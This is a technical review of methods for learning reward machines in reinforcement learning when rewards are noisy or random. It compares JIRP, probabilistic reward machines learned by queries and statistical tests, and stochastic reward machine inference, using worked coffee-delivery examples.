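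Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use L* to learn reward machines with numerical outputs. In their treasure-hunting example, the sequence map, guide, treasure, jeweler earns rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35, and one membership query returns all four numbers. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the machine's size, but the agent must be able to return to the start at any time. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) also answers L*'s queries with rewards from the environment. Dohmen and colleagues later used statistical tests instead of single answers.

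*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) extends a different approach that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2019. In their example, the agent can see only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. A one-state reward machine reproduces these rewards perfectly, since the label already shows that the agent has eaten a cookie. But that machine doesn't help the agent remember where the cookie is.

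So they search for a machine whose state helps predict the next observation, rather than one that matches the rewards. For the cookie task, a perfect machine by this standard has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. The machine only has to record what the agent has learned about the cookie's location, not predict which room it will appear in, so chance doesn't create a contradiction. A limit on the number of states keeps the machine small.

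This avoids the problem of noisy rewards, but the learned machine can fail to remember facts that affect only the rewards. For example, carrying A's coffee instead of B's makes no difference to what the robot sees next. If the observations don't include the reward, separating the two cases doesn't improve predictions, so the search wrongly merges them. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the reward can always be part of the observation, but then the machine has to predict the random rewards too.

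### The same labels with different rewards

Now suppose the coffee rewards are random again. In two separate episodes, the robot fetches a cup from A and delivers it:

| | {a} | {o} |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0 | 1 |
| Second episode | 0 | 0 |

No deterministic machine of any size fits both traces. Any such machine is in the same state p after {a} in both episodes, so the formula requires both o(p, {o}, 1) and o(p, {o}, 0) to be true. JIRP keeps increasing n and never finds a solution.

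Corazza and colleagues call such traces prefix-inconsistent, meaning that they begin with the same labels but have different rewards over that stretch. JIRP can't avoid them for long because its proof relies on the agent trying every possible sequence, and an agent that keeps exploring also repeats sequences. Each repeat of this delivery has an 18% chance of earning a different reward from the previous one.

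Wrong labels can cause the same contradiction even when rewards are exact. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which faulty sensors report an office in three cells, only one of which is the office. The label "office" then comes with a reward only sometimes, so no reward machine fits. The paper extends JIRP to keep probabilities for the labels and update them as more sensor readings come in.

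### Noise mistaken for memory

If no label sequence repeats, a consistent machine always exists, but it can be much too big. Take a task with one state and one label, where every step earns 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 at random. The agent has a single trace of six steps with rewards 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The smallest machine that fits has four states, which it visits in a cycle:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
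|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| State before the step | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₀ | q₁ |

Three states aren't enough. With only one label, each state has one output and one successor. The first three rewards are all different, so each must come from a different state. The fourth reward is 1.0, so the machine must be back in the first state, the only one that outputs 1.0. That state leads to the one that outputs 0.9, so the fifth reward would have to be 0.9, but it is 1.0.

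The three extra states only encode random variation in the rewards. The four-state machine predicts that the seventh reward will be 1.1, which is right one time in three. If the reward is 0.9 or 1.0 instead, the smallest consistent machine needs six states.

With a single label, the smallest machine has as many states as the trace has steps, minus the length of the longest ending that also occurred earlier in the trace. Here the last two rewards, 1.0 and 0.9, match the first two, so the machine has 6 − 2 = 4 states. Long repetitions are rare in random data, so for a trace of 1,000 steps, the smallest machine has more than 990 states at least 98% of the time. If the reward could take any value between 0.9 and 1.1, exact repeats would almost never occur, and every step would have its own state.

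Requiring the smallest machine therefore doesn't prevent overfitting when the machine must also reproduce every reward. It can even lead the solver to a machine whose states track the wrong information. Suppose the robot takes coffee from A in three episodes and walks to the office, with five, six and seven unlabeled steps on the way. It earns rewards of 1, 0 and 1. A machine needs at least two states to fit these rewards, and two are enough if it switches between them at every unlabeled step. The resulting machine gives a reward when the number of unlabeled steps is odd, whether or not the robot has coffee.

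This machine has both kinds of error. It separates odd walks from even ones, which actually behave alike, and it merges having coffee with not having it. A visit to the office without coffee can reveal the second error, but the first will remain, because JIRP never removes a trace from its sample and any new machine must still be consistent with the 0. QRM then makes this worse by using the machine's predicted rewards to update the Q-values of the states the robot isn't in.

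When Corazza and colleagues ran JIRP on tasks with noisy rewards, it timed out while trying larger and larger machines.

### Averaging before learning

Neider describes a "naive" method for handling noisy rewards. It collects many runs of the same trajectory, averages the reward at each position, and learns an ordinary reward machine from the averages. In his mining example, four sales of gold at 1.9, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 become a single reward of 2.05. Repeated traces no longer contradict each other, because each label sequence now has only one sequence of rewards.

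The averages still aren't exact. If first cups from A average 0.91 and second cups 0.89, JIRP treats them as different rewards and adds a state. The version that Corazza and colleagues tested therefore combines averages that are close enough that they could have the same true mean. This requires a bound on the noise and the smallest distance between two different means. By Hoeffding's inequality, separating A's coffee from B's takes about 185 repetitions of each delivery, as in ALERGIA's test.

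Averaging also assumes that each reward's randomness is independent of earlier rewards. Suppose machine A breaks with probability 0.1 at each use and then stays broken for the rest of the episode. The average reward is 0.9 for the first cup, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third. A reward machine learned from these averages needs new states for every further delivery, although two states, working and broken, would be enough.

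The most demanding requirement is that the agent can replay a whole trajectory on demand, returning to the start and reproducing every step, including the ones that depend on chance. It can't repeatedly sample a single transition of the reward machine because it doesn't yet know which histories share a state. If a robot moves as intended 90% of the time, it can repeat a 20-step walk exactly in about one attempt out of eight. For a 100-step walk, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so 185 repetitions would take around seven million attempts. In one of Corazza and colleagues' two test environments, the averaging method got stuck trying to collect just five samples per trajectory.

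## Probabilistic reward machines learned by queries and statistical tests, 2021–2022

L* adds a state whenever the same test gives different results after two histories, so random results make it add states without end. At the 2022 ICAPS conference on automated planning, Dohmen and colleagues presented a learner that makes the same queries as L* but counts the rewards it receives. It separates two histories only if a statistical test finds that their counts differ too much. The same six researchers had released a draft in 2021, *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021), which differs from the published paper in several definitions.

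### Hidden states and reward-determinism

An agent whose rewards come from a PRM sees the labels and rewards but not the machine's state. Several paths through the machine may fit what it saw, and the probability of a reward sequence is the sum over all of them. Dohmen and colleagues calculate this sum with a matrix H(ℓγ) for each label ℓ and reward γ. The entry in row i and column j is the transition probability τ(yᵢ, ℓ, yⱼ) if that transition has reward γ, and 0 otherwise. Then

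P(r₁ … rₙ | ℓ₁ … ℓₙ) = y_I · H(ℓ₁r₁) ⋯ H(ℓₙrₙ) · **1**,

where y_I is a row vector that puts all the probability on the initial state, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the final states.

The sum has at most one term if the PRM is reward-deterministic, because the labels and rewards then determine the machine's state. The coffee PRM has this property if the random draw happens at delivery, but not if it happens at the coffee machine.

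In the 2021 draft, a transition's reward depended only on the old state and the label, so a random reward had to come from a random transition at an earlier step. In the published version, the reward can also depend on the new state, so the random transition and its reward can occur in the same step.

### A table of reward counts

The learner keeps an observation table. Each row is a history, written as labels with the rewards received. Each column is a test, which is a continuation ending in a label. The cell records how often each reward followed that last label. Here is part of a possible table for the coffee task, with the single test {o} and without the steps where nothing happens:

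| History | Times {o} came next | Rewards of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2,000 | 0 |
| {a}/0 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| {b}/0 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| {a}/0, {o}/1 | 1,800 | 0 |
| {a}/0, {o}/0 | 200 | 0 |

The last row has little data because the robot can choose where it goes but not what reward it gets, and only one in ten deliveries of A's coffee fails. The draft's rows contained labels without rewards, so it would have merged the last two rows. Keeping the rewards makes it possible to learn a coffee machine that breaks and then stays broken, since the first 0 reveals the breakage. But when earlier rewards don't matter, keeping them divides the same data among more rows.

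Two cells are compatible if the learner finds no statistical difference between them, and two rows are compatible if their cells are compatible for every test. The difference test is the Hoeffding test from ALERGIA, but its published definition contains what looks like a misprint. Under that definition, two histories are different if *either* both have data *or* the frequency of some reward differs by more than the threshold. Read literally, this would make any two histories with data different, and even a history different from itself. Velasquez and colleagues require data on both sides *and* a gap above the threshold, which also fits the published paper's discussion, where the test separates only traces with recorded data. Dohmen and colleagues adapted their table from Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, whose definition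 requires data on both sides plus one of two further conditions. The "either" may be left over from that definition.

Dohmen and colleagues suggest setting the test's error level α to 1/M³, where M is the number of samples so far. With a fixed α, a learner that keeps testing would keep finding false differences. Shrinking α makes these errors eventually stop, but real differences take longer to detect. For the 8,000 samples in the table, α is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and the threshold is nearly three times its value at α = 0.05. Separating A's coffee from B's takes about 1,400 deliveries of each, compared with 185 in the earlier ALERGIA example. The table has 2,000 of each, which puts the threshold at 0.17, just below the gap of 0.20.

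### From rows to states

Compatibility doesn't always divide the rows into separate groups. Suppose the office has a third coffee machine, C, whose coffee earns a reward of 1 in 80% of deliveries. With about 2,000 deliveries of each kind, C's row is compatible with both A's and B's, but A's and B's aren't compatible with each other.

The learner resolves this by representing each row with the compatible row that has the most data. If the robot has used machine C most, C's row represents all three kinds of coffee, so the learner puts them all in one state, wrongly merging A's and B's coffee even though its own test distinguishes them.

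Before it builds a machine, the learner checks two conditions:

- The table is *closed* if every observed one-step extension of a row is compatible with some representative. Otherwise the machine would have a transition with nowhere to go, and the learner adds the extension as a new row.
- The table is *consistent* if compatible rows stay compatible after the same label and reward, wherever both extensions have occurred. Otherwise the learner adds a test that exposes the difference.

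In the mining task, the test "market" can't separate the starting history from the one in which equipment has been found, but it can separate them after ore is added to both. The learner therefore adds the test "ore, then market", which separates the original rows.

Once both conditions hold, the learner builds a hypothesis in which each state consists of a representative and the last reward received. The table above gives four reachable states: empty-handed after a reward of 0, empty-handed after a reward of 1, holding A's coffee, and holding B's coffee. This is the correct PRM for the task. The second empty-handed state is the duplicate that reward-determinism requires.

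The learner takes the transition probabilities from the frequencies in the representative's own row, without pooling the counts of the rows it merges. If it merges A's and B's coffee, the merged state predicts a reward with probability 0.9 or 0.7, depending on which row has more data, rather than the average. If a label has followed a representative fewer than a set number of times, the hypothesis sends that transition to a failure state, which it never leaves and where the reward is always 0.

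### Paying the agent to answer questions

As in Gaon and Brafman's method, the agent has to answer L*'s membership queries by producing the label sequences itself. Dohmen and colleagues train it to do this using Q-learning on a temporary reward machine, which has n + 1 states in a row for a query with n labels. The machine gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the query, and gives 0 and stays in the same state after any other label. Meanwhile, the learner records the real rewards from the environment in its table.

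For the query {a}, {o}, the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching coffee machine A and another 1 for then reaching the office. It still receives both if it passes machine B on the way, but the learner records the real reward under {a}, {b}, {o}, so the queried cell gets no new data. As printed, the algorithm also records steps with an empty label, so reaching the office after five uneventful steps and reaching it after six count as different histories.

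The query may also specify rewards, but the temporary machine ignores them because the agent can't control them. To learn what follows a failed delivery of A's coffee, the robot has to keep delivering coffee until a delivery fails.

Equivalence queries use the same setup, but with the hypothesis in place of the temporary machine. The agent now learns from the environment's rewards, so it practises the actual task while the learner looks for a trace that contradicts the hypothesis. The algorithm stops if a fixed number of episodes produces no counterexample.

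### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample is a sequence of labels and rewards that is impossible under the hypothesis, or one that leads to its failure state. If A's coffee always earns 1 under the hypothesis, the first rejected cup contradicts it. If the hypothesis gives that reward a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9, no cup can contradict it, because both rewards are possible.

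The learner can therefore stop with a wrongly merged state. Suppose it has 500 deliveries each of A's and B's coffee when it builds its hypothesis. The gap of 0.2 is below the threshold, so the learner creates one "holding coffee" state. Every later delivery earns 0 or 1, and the hypothesis allows both, so no delivery is a counterexample. The new deliveries go into the table, and after enough of them the test would separate the two rows. But the algorithm builds a new hypothesis only after a counterexample, so it returns the old hypothesis and the robot goes on using whichever coffee machine is nearer.

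Wrongly added states can remain for the same reason. A state added only because of unlucky samples has slightly wrong probabilities, but it usually doesn't make any real trace impossible. Tappler and colleagues also compare the observed frequencies with the hypothesis during equivalence queries, a check that Dohmen and colleagues leave out.

The draft by Velasquez and colleagues had the opposite problem, because it counted a label sequence as a counterexample whenever the sequence earned a different reward than before. Two deliveries of A's coffee earn different rewards 18% of the time, so counterexamples would keep appearing even if the hypothesis were perfect.

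### Convergence in the limit

Dohmen and colleagues state that the hypotheses converge to the true PRM with probability one. If the true PRM has k states, their theorem requires episodes of at least k² + 1 steps. If some label sequences can't occur in the environment, the learned machine only has to be correct for those that can. The proof adapts a result by Tappler and colleagues for uniformly random exploration. To imitate random exploration, the agent begins each query with a very low learning rate, so it acts almost at random for a while.

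The theorem is about the limit as the number of equivalence queries goes to infinity. The printed algorithm stops at the first equivalence query that finds no counterexample, so the theorem doesn't cover the machine the algorithm returns. A version that kept sampling and rebuilding its hypothesis would eventually distinguish A's coffee from B's.

The episode length also looks too short for an environment like the office. The coffee task's PRM has four states, which gives 17 steps. If fetching and delivering a cup takes 20 steps, a 17-step episode never contains a delivery, and the learner can't discover that delivering coffee earns a reward. The lemma behind this length compares whole decision processes, using their number of states. With 108 cells and four machine states, the product process has 432 states, and the same formula gives 186,625 steps. Counting only the machine's states is reasonable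 when every label can occur at every step.

### Does a deterministic machine need exponentially many states?

Dohmen and colleagues say that an exponential increase in size is "required" to move the randomness into the environment and use a deterministic reward machine for the rewards. Their theorem states that an environment with m states and a reward-deterministic PRM with n states can be converted into an equivalent system made up of an environment with mn states and a deterministic reward machine with O(2ⁿ) states.

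This is an upper bound. The construction tracks the set of states that the PRM could be in, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets. Proving that the increase is necessary would require a family of PRMs for which every deterministic machine is that large, and the paper doesn't give one.

The construction also has a problem because the new environment keeps the old labels. The robot's last two steps are still labelled {a}, {o} whether or not the office accepts the cup. A deterministic machine, however many states it has, therefore gives the same reward either way, while the original system gives 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest.

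If the new environment may add the outcome of the draw to its labels, a machine with a single state is enough. The environment tracks the PRM's state and includes the reward due in each label, and the machine outputs that reward. The translation is impossible with the old labels, but more informative labels allow it without an exponential increase. The case for PRMs doesn't depend on the claimed exponential increase, since they keep the randomness of the reward separate from the environment and can represent rewards that no deterministic machine can.

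### The coffee machine relearned

The main experiment uses an office grid where the coffee machine malfunctions 10% of the time and stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward. The PRM that generated the rewards has five states: start, good cup, weak cup, and two final states that give no further rewards. The learner returned a machine with four states, in which delivery earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.91 (the true value is 0.9) and 0 otherwise.

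The learner was right to remove a state. The robot sees the same label and receives the same reward of 0 whether it picks up a good or a weak cup, so both cases have the same history until delivery. One state can represent that history, with the random draw moved to the delivery. No policy could benefit from separate states, because the robot cannot tell which cup it is holding. The two final states in the learned machine behave alike, but reward-determinism requires both, one for accepted coffee and one for rejected coffee.

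Dohmen and colleagues also tried the algorithm on other small environments and PRMs, and report that it consistently learned the machine in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. The running time grew exponentially with the number of states in the true PRM but only linearly with the number of transitions.

When the labels described places, a larger environment could make some labels very rare, and the algorithm then struggled to learn correct machines. The size of the environment made little difference when the labels described the agent's actions, because every label was available everywhere.

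Dohmen and colleagues blame their statistical test for this. The test can't find a difference between two histories if one has no data, so the learner treats an unvisited history as compatible with every other. The test also can't distinguish an impossible sequence from one the agent hasn't tried yet. They suggest giving the learner an oracle that identifies which label sequences can occur. They don't report how often learning failed, how much reward the agents earned, or how another method did on the same tasks. The experiments show that the method can work on small problems, but not how often it adds or merges states wrongly.

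The draft includes a passive version that learns from a fixed policy. Velasquez and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of an optimal coffee-delivery policy and built a table from the traces. The PRM showed that delivered coffee doesn't always earn a reward, which they suggest could prompt an operator to look for a fault. The PRM had no transitions for decorations, because the policy never steps on one. Such a machine describes what happens under that policy, so an agent can't safely use it to plan a different route.

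### A defect that lasts

The coffee machine in the experiment makes a new random draw for every cup. Suppose instead that machine A is either sound or defective for the whole episode, with equal probability. Each cup earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the machine is sound and 0.5 if it is defective. The labels do not show which it is.

The first cup earns a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. A success makes it more likely that the machine is sound, so the probability for the second cup rises to

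(0.9² + 0.5²) / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.757.

After a failure it falls to

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.567.

In general, after s successes and f failures, the odds that the machine is sound are 1.8ˢ × 0.2ᶠ to 1. If p is the corresponding probability, the next cup earns 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4p:

| | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.515 |
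| One success | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.527 |
| Two successes | 0.806 | 0.657 | 0.546 |

Each pair of counts gives a different probability. The odds equal 9ˢ / 5ˢ⁺ᶠ, and since 9 and 5 have no common factor, the fraction determines both s and f.

In a reward-deterministic PRM, the labels and rewards so far lead to exactly one state, and that state has one probability of success on the next delivery. Each pair of counts therefore needs its own state. The counts have no limit, so no finite reward-deterministic PRM is exact. Without this restriction, the labels and rewards don't have to determine the state, and a PRM needs only seven states: a start state, plus "empty-handed", "good cup" and "weak cup" for each of the machine's two conditions.

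This is a known difference between ordinary automata and probabilistic ones. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that deterministic and nondeterministic finite automata can represent the same languages, but that the corresponding equivalence fails for hidden Markov models, which generate random outputs from states hidden from an observer. Probabilistic automata are equivalent to hidden Markov models, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) also reports that some probabilistic automata have no deterministic equivalent. Tracking sets of possible states, as in the O(2ⁿ) construction, shows which outputs are possible but loses their probabilities.

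The lasting defect is close to a standard example from this literature. *Signatures of Infinity* (2015) describes a coin whose bias is drawn once and then kept. Any single sequence of tosses is memoryless, but someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about it from earlier tosses. Crutchfield's *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) includes a mixture of two biased coins among the processes that need infinitely many predictive states, although each coin alone needs only one. It describes an observer's best guess about the hidden state as a probability distribution over the possible states, which for machine A is the single number p. An agent that knew the seven-state PRM could update p after every delivery, but p can take infinitely many values.

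### What the learner does with the defect

With the lasting defect, the number of states the learner finds depends on how much data it has. Suppose every episode has two deliveries from machine A, and the observed frequencies match the true probabilities. After 1,000 episodes, the thresholds are too high to separate the three histories (first cup, cup after a success, cup after a failure), so the learner puts them all in one state. After 10,000 episodes, the cup after a failure gets its own state. After 100,000 episodes, each history has its own state. The next cup can have 55 different probabilities of success with ten deliveries per episode, and 5,050 with 100 deliveries.

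The learner is right to add each of these states, because each one separates histories that have different futures. But when episodes have no maximum length, the learner is always missing some states it needs, so the number it has learned mostly reflects how long it has been running.

A reward machine can still be useful without being exact. Suppose B's coffee always earns 1 with probability 0.7, whatever happened before. A robot with a single state for A's coffee sees no difference between A and B and earns 0.70 on average for its second delivery. A robot with a separate state for "after a failure" can start with A, stay with it after a success and switch to B after a failure. Its second delivery then earns an average of 0.7 × 0.757 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.74. In a very long episode, a robot that keeps count can earn almost 0.8 per delivery, because it ends up using A when A is sound and B otherwise.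 It would earn about an eighth less if it merged the histories into a single state.

Some approximations also need little memory. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) studies processes with a countable infinity of predictive states and finds that finite memory can simulate an optimal predictor to any desired precision. For the coffee machine, the probability gets close to 0.9 or 0.5 after enough deliveries, so further counting changes little. Dohmen and colleagues' learner instead approximates by merging whatever the test can't yet separate, whether or not the difference matters to the agent.

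### What the label-only assumption leaves out

The convergence theorem does not cover the lasting defect. Dohmen and colleagues require each reward to be drawn independently given the labels so far, so the probability of a reward sequence must be the product of the separate reward probabilities. With the defect, two successes in a row have probability 0.7 × 0.757 = 0.53, while the product rule gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

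If earlier rewards never affect later ones, as the theorem assumes, then any two states that a reward-deterministic PRM can reach by the same labels must have the same distribution of future rewards. An SRM, which has deterministic transitions and random outputs, could therefore represent the same rewards with no more states. The PRM's random transitions would be an advantage when past rewards carry information about later ones, but the theorem excludes that case.

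Even when the assumption holds, a small PRM may have no finite reward-deterministic equivalent. Suppose every cup of coffee starts out full, the robot spills it with probability 0.1 each time it goes through a doorway, and delivering it to the office earns 1 if the cup is still full and 0 otherwise. After n doorways, delivery earns 1 with probability 0.9ⁿ. The labels determine this probability, and three states are enough for an ordinary PRM: "empty-handed", "full cup" and "spilled cup". But going through a doorway earns 0 whether or not the coffee spills, so the state can't be inferred from the rewards. A reward-deterministic PRM would need a different state for every number of doorways.

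The convergence theorem assumes only that a finite PRM encodes the reward, and this three-state machine satisfies that assumption. The learner can approximate the machine with more and more states but can't reach an equivalent finite one. The theorem must therefore also assume that a finite *reward-deterministic* PRM exists. Tappler and colleagues' version makes this kind of assumption, since it requires a deterministic model in which all histories fall into finitely many classes.

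The difficulty goes away if the agent can see the PRM's state. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give an example in which a warehouse robot finds its item not ready 20% of the time and the delivery point occupied 10% of the time. They assume that the agent knows the PRM and observes its state at every step, so it doesn't have to learn the machine. After enough steps, the main term in their bound on the reward lost during learning doesn't grow with the number of machine states, whereas the loss of a standard algorithm on the product process can grow with the square root of that number. They justify the assumption on the grounds that people write the reward function themselves in most applications. This justification doesn't cover randomness that nobody knows about, such as an undiscovered defect in a coffee machine.

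## Stochastic reward machines learned by constraint solving, 2022

JIRP can't learn from random rewards because its machine has to reproduce every observed reward exactly. At the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2022, Corazza and colleagues presented stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), which only requires the machine's output to be close to each reward. SRMI must be given in advance a limit on how far a reward can stray from its mean, but the agent doesn't have to repeat whole trajectories and the learner doesn't compare frequencies.

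### Only the means matter

SRMI learns a stochastic reward machine (SRM), whose output function σ assigns a reward distribution to each state and label. Corazza and colleagues use continuous distributions, each confined to an interval [a, b]. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval is a single point.

Suppose for now that the office tips the coffee robot, since its rewards of 0 and 1 don't fit this setting. The tip for A's coffee is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.0, and the tip for B's anywhere between 1.0 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.1. Arriving without coffee earns 0. The smallest correct SRM has three states: empty-handed, holding A's coffee, and holding B's coffee.

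The learner doesn't need to recover the distributions themselves. Corazza and colleagues call two SRMs *equivalent in expectation* if their outputs have the same mean at every step of every label sequence. Such machines lead to the same optimal policy, and the reason is visible in the value of an action under a policy π:

Q(s, u, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ( E[σ(u, ℓ)] + γ V(s′, u′) ).

The sum is over the next states s′, ℓ is the label of the step, u′ is the next machine state, and V is the value of continuing with π. The reward distribution affects the value only through its mean, so a fixed tip of 1.0 for A's coffee would leave the value of every policy unchanged.

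The proof uses this replacement to compare machines with different states and transitions. If both machines output means instead of distributions, they become ordinary reward machines that give the same rewards for every label sequence. They describe the same task, so the same policy is best for both. The argument applies to an agent that maximizes expected reward, but an agent that also wanted steady tips would need to know their spread.

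### One changed constraint

The noise tolerance ε_c is a bound on how far any reward can be from its mean. Corazza and colleagues assume that the agent knows it, for example because a sensor comes with a specified measurement error. A trace with rewards r₁ … rₖ is *ε_c-consistent* with an SRM if

|rᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ ε_c for every i,

where μᵢ is the mean of the SRM's output at step i.

SRMI builds this condition into JIRP's logical formula. JIRP had a true-or-false variable o(p, ℓ, r) for each state, label and reward. SRMI has a single real number o(p, ℓ) for each state and label, which stands for the mean output. If the machine is in state p after the labels λ, and the next label ℓ came with reward r, the new constraint is

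x(λ, p) → |o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε_c.

The constraints on the transitions stay the same. Because the formula now mixes logic with arithmetic, Corazza and colleagues solve it with Z3, a program that handles both. They search for the smallest machine as in JIRP.

Some number lies within ε_c of every reward in a set exactly when the largest and smallest rewards are at most 2ε_c apart. So two histories can't share a state if the same continuation has earned rewards more than 2ε_c apart after them. Otherwise, nothing in the data prevents them from sharing one. Neither the average reward nor how often each reward occurred matters.

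The six-step trace in which JIRP mistook noise for memory shows the effect. Its rewards were 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, all with the same label:

| Tolerance ε_c | States in the smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

With ε_c = 0.05, the machine alternates between two states. The rewards on odd steps were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, all within 0.05 of 1.05, and the rewards on even steps were 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, all within 0.05 of 0.95. The difference between odd and even steps is due only to noise. With the correct tolerance of 0.1, one state with an output of 1.0 covers all six rewards.

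### Shifting outputs and adding states

SRMI keeps two collections of traces. The set A contains every trace so far, and the set X contains only the counterexamples, which are traces that weren't ε_c-consistent with the hypothesis when they arrived. After each episode of QRM, SRMI does the following:

1. It adds the new trace to A. If the trace fits the hypothesis, the agent goes on to the next episode.
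2. If the trace doesn't fit, SRMI adds it to X. It then checks whether the hypothesis can fit all of X with new outputs but the same states and transitions.
3. If shifting the outputs isn't enough, the solver finds a smallest machine that fits X.
4. SRMI re-estimates the mean outputs from A and resets the agent's Q-values.

Corazza and colleagues call a counterexample Type 1 if shifting the outputs repairs the hypothesis, and Type 2 if the hypothesis needs a new structure. A Type 1 repair keeps the machine as small as possible, because the solver has already ruled out all smaller machines.

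Here is how SRMI might learn the tipping task with ε_c = 0.1. It starts with a one-state hypothesis that always outputs 0:

| Episode | The robot brings | Tip | Predicted range | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's coffee | 1.02 | −0.1 to 0.1 | shift the output to 1.02 |
| 2 | nothing | 0 | 0.92 to 1.12 | add a "holding coffee" state |
| 3 | B's coffee | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.12 | shift its output to 1.095 |
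| 4 | A's coffee | 0.93 | 0.995 to 1.195 | add a third state |

The prediction in episode 3 assumes that the solver sent {b} to the same state as {a}, which the constraints allowed because no counterexample contained {b}. At that point, one output could still fit both kinds of coffee, since 1.02 and 1.17 are only 0.15 apart. The tip of 0.93 in episode 4 is 0.24 below the tip for B's coffee, so no single output can be within 0.1 of both.

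Each state has only one output for {o}, and the rewards 0, 0.93 and 1.17 are all more than 0.2 apart, so a machine now needs three states to fit them. These may not be the right three states, because if the robot took an odd number of steps with A's coffee and an even number with B's, the solver could use that difference instead of the label. Later deliveries would contradict the resulting machine, and SRMI would have to search again.

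### Estimating the means

The solver only looks for outputs that satisfy the constraints, so the outputs it finds may be far from the true means. Corazza and colleagues give an example in which one label earns between 0 and 1 and another earns between 10 and 100. The second label's range sets the tolerance at 45. The solver may then choose any output from −44 to 45 for the first label, because all of these are within 45 of every reward between 0 and 1.

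SRMI therefore adjusts the outputs after every repair. It runs the new hypothesis on all traces in A that are consistent with it and collects the rewards observed on each transition. Each transition's new output is the *midrange* of its rewards, the point halfway between the smallest and the largest.

Using the average instead of the midrange could undo the repair. Suppose the tips on one transition were 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 1.09. Their average is 0.9625, which is more than 0.1 away from 1.09, so the hypothesis would be inconsistent with its own data. The midrange is 1.0, which is within 0.1 of all four. If the noise is symmetric, the midrange is also an unbiased estimate of the mean. For uniform noise, it is a better estimate than the average, with a standard error of about 0.0014 after 100 tips, compared with 0.0058.

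If the noise is asymmetric, the midrange is a wrong estimate of the mean however many rewards the learner has. Tips that are usually close to 1.1 but occasionally as low as 0.9 have a midrange near 1.0 and a higher mean. For such cases, Corazza and colleagues keep two copies of the hypothesis with the same states and transitions. SRMI detects counterexamples with one copy, which outputs midranges, and the agent learns its policy from the other, which outputs averages.

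### The convergence argument

Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one. The argument has six steps:

1. The agent sometimes acts at random, so it repeats every possible trajectory that fits into an episode infinitely often.
2. If no choice of outputs makes the current structure correct, some trajectory can produce a Type 2 counterexample. The agent eventually finds one, provided its episodes reach the same impractical length that JIRP's proof requires.
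3. SRMI never goes back to a structure it has rejected. Suppose the old structure could fit the present X with some outputs. Since X only grows, the same outputs would have fitted the smaller X at the time, and SRMI would have shifted the outputs instead of rejecting the structure.
4. The true machine fits every trace, so, as in JIRP's proof, the hypothesis can't outgrow it and must eventually settle on one structure.
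5. In that final structure, all rewards on any one transition come from distributions with the same mean. If the means differed, two rewards more than 2ε_c apart would eventually fall on the transition and force another change.
6. The midranges therefore converge to the true means. By the result on equivalence in expectation, the agent's policy converges to an optimal one.

As long as ε_c bounds the noise, step 4 ensures that SRMI's machine never has more than the true number of states, whatever rewards the learner sees. Frequency tests can't guarantee this because they have an error rate, and a long enough series of unlucky rewards can always make them split a state. Some of the states in SRMI's machine may still track the wrong thing for a while, as in the example with odd and even steps.

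The last step requires counterexamples to keep occurring, because SRMI re-estimates the means only after a counterexample. They do keep occurring if the noise fills the whole tolerance. The midrange is never exactly right, so the predicted range always misses a small part of the true range at one end, and eventually a reward falls there.

But as printed, the algorithm also resets the Q-values after each counterexample, so the agent has to relearn its policy infinitely often. Corazza and colleagues don't discuss this. With uniform noise, the resets become rarer over time. After n rewards, the predicted range misses about 1/(2n) of the true range on average, so the wait for the next counterexample grows roughly in proportion to n.

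### Differences that the tolerance hides

Step 5 requires the paper's Assumption 1, which not every SRM satisfies. Let ε_c be half the width of the widest reward distribution in the true machine. The assumption is that any two of the machine's reward distributions that fit together into a single interval of width 2ε_c have the same mean.

Corazza and colleagues give a pair of reward distributions that violates it, one uniform on [0.1, 0.2] and the other uniform on [0, 1]. The second sets the tolerance at 0.5. Both fit in the interval from 0 to 1, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5. If these were the tips for two kinds of coffee, every tip would be within 0.5 of a single output of 0.5, so SRMI would put both kinds in one state. A robot that then used whichever coffee machine was nearer could earn 0.15 per cup on average instead of 0.5, and no further delivery would contradict its reward machine.

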